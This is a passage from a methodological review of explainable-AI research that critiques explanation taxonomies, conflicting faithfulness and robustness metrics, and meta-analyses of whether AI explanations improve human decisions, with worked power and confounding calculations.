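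Chen and colleagues turn the vague goal of "debugging" into a question with a right answer, which is an advance, but they describe a plan and report no results from it. The final study also compares only the two kinds of heatmap, without a group that sees no explanation, so it could show which method is better but not how useful either one is.

### One name for several quantities

Sorting by property might avoid some of the problems of sorting by method, because researchers can calculate a property such as faithfulness for many methods. Subhash, Chen and colleagues surveyed the formulas for such properties in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found that papers name the properties inconsistently. Different papers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. "Completeness" can mean that an explanation leaves out nothing important, or that its feature weights add up exactly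 to a change in the model's output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced one formula in 2018 as a measure of complexity, but it calculates how unstable an explanation is.

An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues identified 12 properties. Subhash and colleagues compared the properties' formulas instead of their names and reduced the 12 to four: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. Homogeneity is whether an explanation is equally good for different groups, for example as faithful for women as for men.

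Standard names would not be enough, because formulas for the same property can give conflicting results. Two common measures of faithfulness, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, test the features identified as important in an explanation. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when those features are kept and the rest are reset to a baseline. A small fall is good, because it means the important features nearly account for the score by themselves. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the important features are reset and the rest are kept. A large fall is good, because it means the score depended on the important features.

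The earlier loan example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how these measures can conflict. The applicant's risk score of 9.5 is the sum of 4 points for combining high utilisation with a short credit history, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for recent inquiries. High utilisation and a short credit history add nothing unless both are present. Suppose one explanation names only late payments and another names only high utilisation.

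| Feature named | Score with only this feature | Fall (sufficiency, lower is better) | Score without this feature | Fall (comprehensiveness, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| High utilisation | 0 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness favour different explanations here, though both are calculated correctly. Late payments are more faithful by sufficiency because they raise the score whatever else is in the application. High utilisation is more faithful by comprehensiveness because correcting it would lower the score the most.

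The applicant wants to know what to correct, so comprehensiveness is the better metric for choosing an explanation. Subhash and colleagues similarly suggest that rejected applicants need a list without false positives, meaning features that would not change the outcome. They contrast this with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions, who can rule out false positives but may never discover an interaction missing from the explanation. They associate comprehensiveness with avoiding false positives and sufficiency with avoiding false negatives. A law stating only that both people need "faithful" explanations would not capture this difference.

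Measures of robustness can conflict in the same way. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation among all inputs within a certain distance of the original, while average-sensitivity is the mean change. For example, one method's weights might shift by 1 point for nine of ten slightly altered loan applications and by 20 points for the tenth, while a second method's weights shift by 5 points for all ten. The first method is then more robust on average (2.9 points against 5) but less robust in the worst case (20 against 5). Nofshin and colleagues found that robustness mattered for a what-if task, but someone applying that finding elsewhere would need to know which measure to use.

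### How often the measures disagree

These examples prove that conflicts are possible, but such conflicts could be rare in practice. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how different measures rank explanation methods for models that process documents. Five faithfulness measures, including sufficiency, agreed strongly with each other. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, showed no correlation with the rest. Infidelity measures how well the feature weights predict the size of changes in the output. Infidelity and monotonicity also distinguished poorly between methods, so noise may explain part of the disagreement.

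Measures for evaluating explanations can disagree. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduced a measure of how well a predictor built from the explanations reproduces the model's output. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, its rankings of four methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with those from an established faithfulness measure and 0.43 with those from infidelity, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness for explanations written in ordinary language. On one set of questions, the tests disagreed on 48% of items, averaged over four language models.

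A law could perhaps use the five measures that agree in *DocXEval* as a single variable. But several of them work by removing features and watching the output, so their agreement may come partly from this shared design. The comparison also doesn't show whether explanations that score high on any of them help people.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of these disagreements are not errors in measuring a single true quantity. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but a list of features can mean either that the features were enough to produce the decision or that the decision depended on them. Measuring faithfulness therefore requires choosing which claim to test, which altered inputs to test it with and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in these terms and conclude that the use of the explanation should guide the choices.

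The intended use of an explanation may not determine every choice about how to produce it. US lending rules, for example, require the stated reasons for refusing credit to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored. Under the official interpretation, a lender may find the main reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. These two baselines can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

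If the right measure depends on the task, a law has to include a rule for choosing it before anyone sees the results. Otherwise researchers could try all eight measures and report whichever one tracks human performance. If the measures were independent and had no real connection with performance, at least one would still pass a 5% significance test about 34% of the time. The actual measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a law found this way would still need testing on new tasks.

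### Classifying the person's task

Ziadeh and Knoche tried to classify tasks in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. They suspected that experiments on explanations contradict each other because the tasks differ in ways researchers don't report. They classify each study by its answers to three questions.

| Question | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Who is analysing? | Knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI |
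| Why? | Diagnostic, prognostic or inferential task, and whether the person starts with a hypothesis |
| What? | Type of data, type of prediction, number of variables, how clear-cut the case is |

A diagnostic task is about the past or present and comes with most of the relevant data, such as checking whether a patient's treatment followed the guidelines. A prognostic task requires a prediction from incomplete data, such as how a patient will respond to a drug. Ziadeh and Knoche add a third type, the inferential task, which involves using incomplete data to explain something that has already happened, such as a decline in a hospital's results.

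Most studies in the survey left out the information the scheme requires. Only 12 of 41 papers tested a system with the experts it was meant for. (The survey's methods section gives the number of studies as 37.) Only one reported how complex its task was, and only one reported how clear-cut its cases were. Existing definitions of complexity would not have helped much with real work either. They count four variables as low, eight as medium and twelve as high, so a hospital dataset with hundreds of variables falls into the same class as one with twelve.

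Ziadeh and Knoche then used the scheme to explain why nine studies found over-reliance on AI advice and four did not. All four studies that did not find it gave experts tasks that matched their work. Of the studies that did, five used online crowd workers with no stake in the outcome, two gave experts tasks unlike their jobs, and three used experts and realistic tasks but found much weaker evidence of over-reliance. These three groups add up to ten studies, not nine. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people rely too much on AI when they have little reason to check it.

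The explanation is plausible, but expertise, motivation and realism vary together in these studies, so any of them could be responsible. The researchers also knew the results when they looked for the pattern. A better test would give the same task to experts and crowd workers and vary the reward for being right.

A more basic problem is that the survey classifies tasks inconsistently in its account of global explanations. Some studies found that these explanations helped people, while two found that they added work without improving performance. According to the survey, both of those two involved predictions from material such as text or images, which people can check for themselves. But its table lists one as a diagnostic task and the other as a task with numerical and categorical data. If the people who designed the categories apply them inconsistently, other researchers are unlikely to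 do better without stricter definitions.

### When a taxonomy makes a prediction

A taxonomy can organise a field well without predicting how useful an explanation will be. Prediction requires a further claim that certain classes of explanation help with certain classes of task.

Some taxonomies recommend different methods for different audiences. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) recommends global methods for developers and people who validate models. It recommends local methods for people who operate a system or are affected by its decisions, because they care about individual cases. Ziadeh and Knoche come close to the opposite conclusion for some of the same people, arguing that subject experts rely less on local explanations and more on global ones because they can judge an individual case from the raw data.

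A doctor using a diagnostic model is both an operator, for whom the first taxonomy favours a local explanation, and an expert, for whom the second favours a global one. An experiment could give one group of doctors local explanations, another group global explanations, and a third only the model's prediction. A single experiment would not establish either taxonomy, but a consistent result across several kinds of expert work would be evidence for one of them.

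More generally, researchers would need to define the classes in advance and have people who don't know the results assign tasks to them. If those people often disagreed, the classes would be too vague to use. The researchers would then use results from some of the tasks to predict which methods will work best on the others. In the tennis example, they might use results for rackets and people to predict the best method for detecting that a model recognises boats by the water around them.

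The predictions should also beat a simple alternative, such as always choosing the method with the best average result on earlier tasks. If they don't, the classes don't help in choosing a method. Neither Chen and colleagues, Schwalbe and Finzel, nor Ziadeh and Knoche report a test of this kind. Ziadeh and Knoche say that future studies need to investigate how their task types affect users.

Chen and colleagues present their taxonomy as deliberately incomplete and argue that researchers have to establish each link by testing a method on a specific use case. They doubt that any method will be equally useful for all the problems covered by a word like "debugging". This caution seems right, given how much results vary within existing classes. A tested link between one method and one kind of bug is more useful to a data scientist than an untested general recommendation.

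However, working on one use case at a time is slow, and defining use cases narrowly makes it slower. Chen and colleagues treat objects that often appear together and objects that rarely do as separate use cases, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. Their approach also relies on generalising, because they advise teams to start with methods that have worked on the same or similar use cases. This assumes that people can recognise similarity before running the test, and a general law faces the same difficulty on a larger scale.

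After each study in their workflow, the team checks whether the calculated metrics, such as faithfulness, correlated with people's success on the use case. If the same metric predicted success in many use cases of one type but not in others, the results would begin to support a conditional law. Teams would need to calculate the metric with the same formula and describe their tasks in the same terms to make that comparison.

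## Meta-analyses comparing types of explanation

Taxonomies sort explanations into types without showing that the type predicts how useful an explanation will be. Researchers can check this with relatively little work through meta-analysis, because the experiments already exist. If feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples differ in how much they help people, the differences should appear when researchers pool many experiments and average the results for each type.

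### A first attempt with nine articles

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) looked for experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. They found 33 suitable articles but could pool only nine. The rest used other kinds of task or measure, showed the same participants several conditions, or left out figures such as standard deviations. Most of the nine tested several versions of an explanation, so they yielded 44 treatments.

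Schemmer and colleagues pooled eleven comparisons between AI support with explanations and AI support without them. The pooled effect was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), so they could not tell whether explanations helped. The prediction interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations on a new task might do considerable harm or considerable good. The largest gain, 1.36, came from showing people similar past cases when they chose an insulin dose, but only 15 people saw those cases. Two of the comparisons tested a confidence score, which Schemmer and colleagues counted as an explanation.

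The meta-analysis included too few studies to compare types of explanation, so it compared types of data. AI support with explanations improved decisions about text by 0.72 but decisions about tables of data by only 0.01. The paper suggests that people may find text more intuitive.

Schemmer and colleagues' results provide no evidence that explanations themselves help more with text, although they suggest a conditional law with the type of data as the task feature. The effect for each type of data was measured against no support at all. People in the treatment groups received the model's prediction as well as an explanation, and the prediction alone could account for the difference. Only three of the eleven comparisons with AI-only support involved text. All three came from one experiment on toxic online comments, and their effects were −0.09, −0.02 and 0.01.

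The two groups also differ in their tasks. The table group contains eight treatments from two articles, and in seven of them people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. In the eighth, people predicted incomes from census data, and the effect was 0.78, slightly above the average for text. The low average for tables may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting crime. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that two articles are a weak basis for the comparison. Study characteristics often vary together in this literature, so *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of people working with AI, treats differences between groups of studies as merely descriptive.

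### Haag's 27 articles

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) had enough studies to compare the three types of explanation. Haag searched three databases and then citations, and found 235 articles that tested at least one type and measured people's performance. Haag then excluded 208 of them.

| Reason for exclusion | Articles |
|---|---|
| No suitable control group | 82 |
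| Unsuitable design, such as showing each person several kinds of support | 47 |
| No objective score for right and wrong decisions | 37 |
| No explanation during the task itself | 19 |
| Participants had to predict the model's output | 15 |
| No standard deviation available | 8 |

The remaining 27 articles reported 33 studies with 131 groups of participants. Eight of the nine articles from the first meta-analysis are among them, so the two analyses are not independent.

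Haag measured performance as the share of decisions a person got right, converted the differences between groups to Hedges' g, and combined them with a random-effects model. This kind of model estimates the average effect across studies and allows for each study having its own true effect, because tasks and participants differ.

Many experiments compare several explanations with a single control group. To avoid counting the same people more than once, Haag divided the size of the control group by the number of comparisons, so 60 people would count as 20 in each of three comparisons. But if the control group happens to perform unusually well, all three effects will still look too small, so the comparisons provide less evidence than three separate experiments would.

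### What explanations add on average

In the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, AI support with explanations improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), and by 0.09 compared with AI support without explanations (0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the model's predictions. For the experiments in the second comparison, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was typically around nine percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 is less than one percentage point.

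The results also varied less in the second comparison, with an I² of 50% against AI-only support and 86% against no support. Haag then removed estimates more than two standard errors from the model's prediction. Removing three estimates from the comparison with no support only lowered I² to 84%, but removing five of 68 from the comparison with AI-only support lowered it to 15% and left the average effect almost unchanged at 0.10.

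Deleting extreme results almost always lowers I², and chance alone would put about three of 68 estimates beyond Haag's threshold, so the figure of 15% makes the studies look more consistent than they are. But if the effect of explanations differed widely from task to task throughout these studies, deleting five estimates would not have removed most of the excess variation. The other 63 estimates are roughly what one would expect if explanations had a similar small effect everywhere and the remaining variation were due to chance.

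The five deleted estimates could be flukes or could come from the few tasks where explanations matter. Haag attributes them to differences in context but does not test which differences are responsible. They are the most interesting results in the dataset for someone looking for a law. If the five share a feature, it would be worth testing in a new experiment, though five cases could easily share one by chance.

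### Larger effects in weaker studies

Haag also used a standard tool for randomised trials to rate each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. The tool's criteria include whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they selected which results to report. Haag rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk.

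| Risk of bias | Effect compared with AI-only support |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The difference between the three groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and its confidence interval included zero. The true benefit of explanations may therefore be smaller than 0.09.

The steady rise in effect from low to high risk is uncertain. Haag reports that the middle effect is significant, but its confidence interval, −0.04 to 0.25, includes zero. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), found effects of 0.07, −0.02 and 0.38 for the same three levels. Both versions found a much larger effect in the high-risk studies, but the newer version has only four of those. When the baseline was no support, low-risk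 studies reported the larger effects.

Even so, this was the only significant moderator Haag found for what explanations add to a prediction. It concerns how researchers ran their experiments, not what participants had to do. Anyone who compares tasks across studies has to rule out study quality as the cause of any difference. If experiments on one kind of task tend to be lower in quality, explanations will appear to help more with that task.

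### Comparing the three types

Haag grouped the comparisons with AI-only support by type of explanation. The earlier version, based on 14 papers, had done the same.

| Type of explanation | Effect in 2024 (95% interval) | Effect in 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Example-based | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
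| Counterfactual | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

In the newer version, only feature attribution has an effect significantly different from zero. Each of these tests compares one type with zero, so the results do not support the conclusion that only attributions work. Choosing between types requires comparing them with each other, and the effect of example-based explanations, 0.07, lies well inside the interval for attributions.

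The amount of evidence also differs, since 23 of the 27 articles tested attributions and only seven tested each of the other types. More data makes the interval narrower, so the same small effect can be significant for attributions but not for examples. If all three types had a true effect of 0.09, one significant result and two non-significant ones would be unsurprising.

The right test is whether the three effects differ by more than chance would explain, and they did not (p = 0.49). The largest gap, between attributions and counterfactuals, is 0.13, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.4, calculated from the published intervals.

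That interval is also too wide to show that the types are equally useful. Attributions could be better than counterfactuals by several times the overall effect of explanations, and this analysis might still have missed it. The evidence shows only that nobody has yet detected a difference, which is weaker than Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance in classification tasks. The order of the types is also unstable, since attributions were last in 2024 and first in 2026.

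The categories are also broad. Haag's counterfactual group includes anchors, which are rules that give conditions sufficient to keep a prediction the same. For a rejected loan applicant, a counterfactual might be "you would have been approved with utilisation of 55%", and an anchor might be "anyone with utilisation above 80% and two late payments is refused". The applicant can act on the counterfactual, while the anchor is more useful for predicting when the model will give the same answer again. Haag acknowledges that the two are logical opposites but groups them because people interpret them in similar ways. The average of −0.02 is therefore weak evidence about either type alone.

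Averaging the effects of each type can also hide the pattern that a conditional law would predict. Suppose attributions have an effect of 0.2 on spotting fake reviews and none on identifying birds, while showing similar cases has no effect on the reviews and an effect of 0.2 on the birds. If researchers have studied both tasks equally often, each type averages 0.1 and the test finds no difference between them. Yet choosing the type to suit the task would give twice the benefit of always using the same one.

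Haag's meta-analysis includes an experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen in which seeing similar images helped people more than a heatmap did on everyday objects, but less on dog breeds. Pooling by type of explanation averages these two results. Haag's test therefore gives no support to the claim that one type is best for all tasks, but it doesn't test whether different tasks need different types.

### Comparable studies or varied tasks

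To test that, Haag would have needed tasks that differ in ways that might matter. The tasks in the 27 articles seem varied. Participants judged whether mushrooms were edible, hotel reviews were fake, borrowers would repay, meals were high in fat and defendants would reoffend. Others identified wild bees or guessed which city a street photograph showed.

But these differences are mostly in what the model predicts, and the person's task hardly changes. In nearly every study, the person looks at a case, sees the model's answer and chooses from a fixed set of options, one of which is correct. Neither the rejected loan applicant nor the compliance officer has a task like this, and Haag's rules would probably have excluded even a good experiment on what either of them does.

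The rules had sensible purposes. A study that scores people's predictions of house prices by their average error has no proportion of correct decisions to pool. People who see explanations in the first half of an experiment may still be using what they learnt in the second half, which could bias a comparison of the two. Participants who predict a model's output try to match it, including its mistakes, whereas participants who make a decision need to notice those mistakes, so an average across both tasks might not describe either one.

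A meta-analysis can only detect a moderator that varies across its studies, however. Haag removed 15 articles because participants predicted the model's output, 19 because they saw no explanation during the task, and 37 because their decisions had no suitable score. These 71 articles are more than twice as many as the 27 that remained, and they contain much of the variation in tasks needed to establish a law. For example, Haag excluded experiments like Hase and Bansal's, in which participants predicted a model's output. Haag's data therefore cannot show whether explanations are more useful for understanding a model than for deciding whether to follow it.

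Haag also averaged over different tasks within some of the included studies. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada had people look for rotten strawberries in simple and complex displays. According to Haag's summary, the model's predictions alone improved performance on the simple displays, while on the complex ones, explanations that also described the system's reliability and goal improved it further. Haag averaged each person's accuracy over both kinds of display, which gives one comparable number but discards the difference between the tasks.

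Haag also reduced the variation in explanations by excluding the random ones from two studies. Papenmeier and colleagues had compared random explanations with faithful ones, and Wang and Ding had compared them with rational ones. Excluding the random explanations makes sense for estimating the benefit of a properly working system, but it removes some of the few comparisons that could show whether faithfulness affects performance.

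Defining AI-only support also involves this kind of choice. Haag counted a prediction with a confidence score as AI-only support, whereas Schemmer and colleagues counted the score as an explanation. A confidence score may help people decide when to follow the model, which would leave less for an explanation to add. Haag combined the different versions of the baseline to have enough data, but notes that the differences may have influenced the results.

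Loosening the rules to pool all 235 articles would add more varied tasks, but measures, designs and participants would vary too, so this alone would not solve the problem. Researchers would do better to vary the task within one experiment and keep everything else the same. A meta-analysis could then pool the difference between tasks from each experiment, instead of comparing one team's task with another's.

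### Cognitive fit theory

Haag interprets the results with cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 to address an older version of the same problem. Researchers had run many experiments on whether people solve problems better with graphs or tables, but had largely failed to establish when each was better.

Vessey argued that graphs suit spatial tasks and tables suit symbolic ones. A spatial task requires people to see relationships in the data, such as whether spending rose faster in spring or autumn. A symbolic task requires them to find specific values, such as how much someone spent in April.

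To explain this, the theory proposes that people form a mental picture of a problem from both the task and the way the information appears. When the two match, there is "no need to transform the mental representation", in Vessey's words as quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*. Otherwise, people have to convert the information before they can use it. For example, someone who needs the exact figure for April from a line graph has to estimate it from the height of the line, which takes time and introduces errors.

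Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested the idea on 128 MBA students. The students saw a year of deposits and withdrawals as either a graph or a table and answered spatial or symbolic questions about them (examples are redrawn in *Decision making with visualizations*). They did markedly better on symbolic questions with tables, the format that matches the task. They also answered spatial questions more accurately with tables, which fits the theory less well. The students preferred tables to graphs, so if the theory is right, asking them which format they liked would have been a poor way to choose one for spatial tasks.

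Dennis and Carte (1998) extended the theory beyond graphs to maps in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*. When a task depended on which areas were next to each other, people with a map made faster and more accurate decisions than people with a table. The theory predicts this result because a map, unlike a table, shows neighbouring areas directly.

Cognitive fit theory comes closer to a general law than anything in the literature on explanations. It specifies which task feature matters, and someone can usually identify that feature from the question before seeing any results. It also makes a prediction about formats that the original experiments did not include. The evidence on spatial questions is mixed, which counts against that part of the theory but also shows that the theory is falsifiable, as a law should be.

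But graphs and tables of the same bank account contain the same information in different forms, whereas explanations also differ in content. A list of weights and a counterfactual contain different facts about the loan model, and the officer could not answer the question about gender from the counterfactual about utilisation, however it was formatted. A theory of explanations would therefore have to cover whether the person gets the necessary information, as well as how easily they can use it.

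### An interpretation and a direct test

Haag treats explanation type as part of how a problem appears to the decision-maker. The same type might fit one task and not another, so its average effect would be small and similar to that of other types. Haag supports this with individual studies. For example, counterfactuals seem to help people explore and learn how a system behaves, whereas highlighting important words did little for people making quick judgements about toxic comments.

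This is a reasonable account of the results, but the results are not evidence for it. Haag did not rate how well each explanation fitted its task or check whether better fit went with larger effects. The lack of a difference between types is equally compatible with the simpler account that explanations add almost nothing to a prediction, whatever the task. If attributions had clearly done better, the same idea could have explained that too, on the grounds that attributions fit classification tasks best, so finding no difference does not support it.

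Like a taxonomy, the theory needs a test in which people who don't know the results do the classifying. They could rate fit by whether the explanation contains the fact that the person doing the task has to find, and whether that person must calculate anything to use it. Haag's dataset would be poorly suited to this test because most of its tasks have the same form.

In *Task-Driven Explanation Strategies*, Wang, Dai and Jin (2026) varied both the task and the explanation to test whether the best type of explanation depends on the task. In two behavioural experiments with 293 and 323 people, example-based explanations improved performance on decision-making tasks, and feature-based explanations improved performance on creative tasks. In two further experiments, with 51 and 47 people, they recorded brain activity, which they interpreted as signs that examples reduced mental effort in decisions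 and that features encouraged wide-ranging thinking in creative work.

A conditional law needs this kind of reversal, which an average for each type would miss. Haag's rules also kept this contrast between making decisions and doing creative work out of the meta-analysis. However, the two kinds of task differ in many ways, including whether there is a right answer, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Haag's averages also don't support the first half of the finding. In the decision tasks Haag studied, example-based explanations did no better than attributions, although the intervals are wide enough to allow for a modest advantage.

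### How many people a test would need

Effects this small require very large experiments. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the standardised mean difference, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For an effect of 0.09, this gives 15.68 / 0.0081, or about 1,940 people per group.

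Few experiments in this field come near that size. With 100 people per group, an experiment would have only about a 10% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. A difference would have to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so any effect it did detect would look at least three times as large as the true one. This helps explain why individual studies contradict each other, since most would find no significant effect and a few would report a much larger one than exists.

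Testing a conditional law is harder still, because it requires comparing two effects. Suppose explanations have an effect of 0.09 on one task and none on another. An experiment needs a group with explanations and a group without them for each task, four in all. The difference between the two effects contains the random error of all four groups, so its variance is twice that of a single effect. The formula becomes

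n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

and the answer is about 3,870 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 15,500 in total. That is twice the 7,706 participants in all of Haag's comparisons with AI-only support. It would settle one question about one explanation on two tasks.

Larger differences can be detected with far fewer people, because the sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. To detect a difference of 0.3 between tasks, researchers would need about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in total. If Wang and colleagues compared two separate groups in their experiment with 293 people, it had 80% power only for effects of about 0.33 or more. That is several times Haag's average, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

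Researchers can also recruit fewer participants by testing each person both with and without explanations, which removes much of the variation between people. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.09 takes about 970 people in total instead of 3,880. However, people may carry over what they learnt from the explanations to the cases without them, which is why Haag excluded such designs. Giving each person more cases to judge also reduces the number of participants needed, because it makes each score more precise, provided people don't get tired or start answering carelessly.

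## Meta-analyses of people working with AI

Other researchers have pooled experiments on the broader question of whether people do better with an AI system than without one. They include tasks that Haag excluded, such as predicting house prices and writing code, and treat the presence of an explanation as one of several possible moderators. The greater variety of tasks gives these researchers a better chance of finding task characteristics that matter.

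### Two baselines

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, so the combination can be compared with either one alone. Suppose a loan officer judges 70% of applicants correctly, a model judges 80% correctly, and the officer using the model judges 76% correctly. The model has raised the officer's accuracy by six points, but the officer using the model is still four points less accurate than the model alone.

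The average result resembled this example. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but did 0.23 worse (0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro and colleagues call it synergy when the combination outperforms both.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular task because the results varied widely. I² was 94% for the gain over people alone and 98% for synergy. The published variances imply a prediction interval of about −0.6 to 1.9 for the gain and −2.4 to 1.9 for synergy, so a new experiment could plausibly find substantial harm or benefit on either measure. A law would have to explain much of this variation.

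Vaccaro and colleagues tested about a dozen moderators, three of which are in the table. A negative number in the last column means that the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
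| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| With an explanation | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without an explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference. This is partly arithmetic, since people gain more from following a strong adviser than a weak one. But that doesn't explain why, when the person was better, the combination outperformed both the person and the AI alone. If people averaged their own answers with the AI's, their performance would fall somewhere between the two.

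Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but the meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis.

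People choose between options or give a number in a decision task, and produce something open-ended, such as a summary or a piece of code, in a creation task. The two kinds of task differed significantly in synergy (p = 0.006) but not in the gain over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks involve routine work that an AI can take over while a person supplies the ideas. The positive figure for creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effect sizes.

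Explanations made no detectable difference in either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on task types, the relative ability of people and AI, and how they divide the work.

That advice goes somewhat further than the evidence. The gain over people alone was 0.03 smaller with explanations than without. The published intervals imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.20 to 0.14 for this difference, which includes 0.09, Haag's estimate of what an explanation adds to AI-only support. The data are therefore evidence against a large average benefit, provided the experiments with and without explanations were otherwise alike, but a benefit as small as Haag's could easily go undetected. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspected that moderators interact, for example that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but had too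 few studies to test this.

### An automated meta-analysis

The same three researchers later built *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents do almost all the work of a meta-analysis and repeat it as new studies appear. It covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and its studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones.

The process began in June 2026 with searches of two databases and with the studies listed in twelve earlier reviews. An agent then collected every paper that cited an included study or was cited by one. Each newly included paper becomes a starting point for the next search. By October 26, this had produced 15,495 records.

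A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. A second agent looked for the full texts, checked them against the eligibility rules and accepted 420. An agent then extracted means, standard deviations and sample sizes from each accepted paper, along with moderators such as task type. The pipeline calculated Hedges' g for each comparison and pooled the results with the same kind of model as in 2024, which accounts for dependence between results from the same experiment.

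The results resemble the earlier ones. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). I² was 93% for the first comparison and 94% for the second. Gains over people alone were larger in smaller experiments, which can be a sign that unfavourable results went unpublished, so 0.53 may be too high.

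The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction) and had an agent from a different company's model family check 30 at each stage too. The agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The full-text disagreements arose when it could not get the paper. At the extraction stage, it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

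This is encouraging, but finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all papers. The human checks were equally small, and the researchers did them themselves. They say that the coding of moderators still needs a larger, independent audit. For a law about explanations, the most important entry is the label for whether the AI gave an explanation. Such labels require more judgement than copying a standard deviation. A chatbot often gives reasons as part of its answer, and two careful readers might disagree about whether that counts as an explanation.

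### Two results on explanations

*AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from working with an AI, compared with working alone, when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The 2024 analysis found no such difference. *AutoAnalysis* did not correct for the number of moderators it tested, but a p-value of 0.002 would still be significant after a strict correction for 20 tests, so the new result is unlikely to be due to chance.

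The results may differ because the systems do. Most of the earlier experiments used conventional models that classify cases or predict numbers, and people saw aids such as highlighted words. *AutoAnalysis* excludes simple predictive models, so language models probably wrote most of its explanations. Both results could be right if written reasons help people more than feature weights do.

The choice of baseline is a bigger obstacle to interpreting either result. Both analyses measure the gain over people working alone, then compare that gain between experiments that included an explanation and experiments that did not. Neither compares explanations with AI-only support. If the systems that gave explanations also gave better answers, explanations would appear to help even if everyone ignored them.

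Statisticians call this confounding. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that comparisons between groups of studies can be confounded even when every study is a randomised trial.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose explanations have no effect, so people gain 0.8 when the AI is better than they are and 0.2 when it is worse, with or without an explanation. Suppose also that there are 20 experiments of equal size, and that those with explanations mostly used a strong AI.

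| | Strong AI (gain 0.8) | Weak AI (gain 0.2) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 8 experiments | 2 experiments | 0.68 |
| Without an explanation | 2 experiments | 8 experiments | 0.32 |

A meta-analysis that didn't account for the strength of the AI would estimate the effect of explanations at 0.36, when that strength is responsible for the entire difference. Comparing experiments with equally strong AI would show that explanations have no effect.

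Confounding can also hide a real benefit. Suppose each explanation adds 0.1, but only four of the ten experiments with explanations used a strong AI, compared with six of the ten without. The averages are then 0.54 with explanations and 0.56 without, so explanations appear useless. Confounding could therefore make both the null result of 2024 and the positive result of 2026 misleading.

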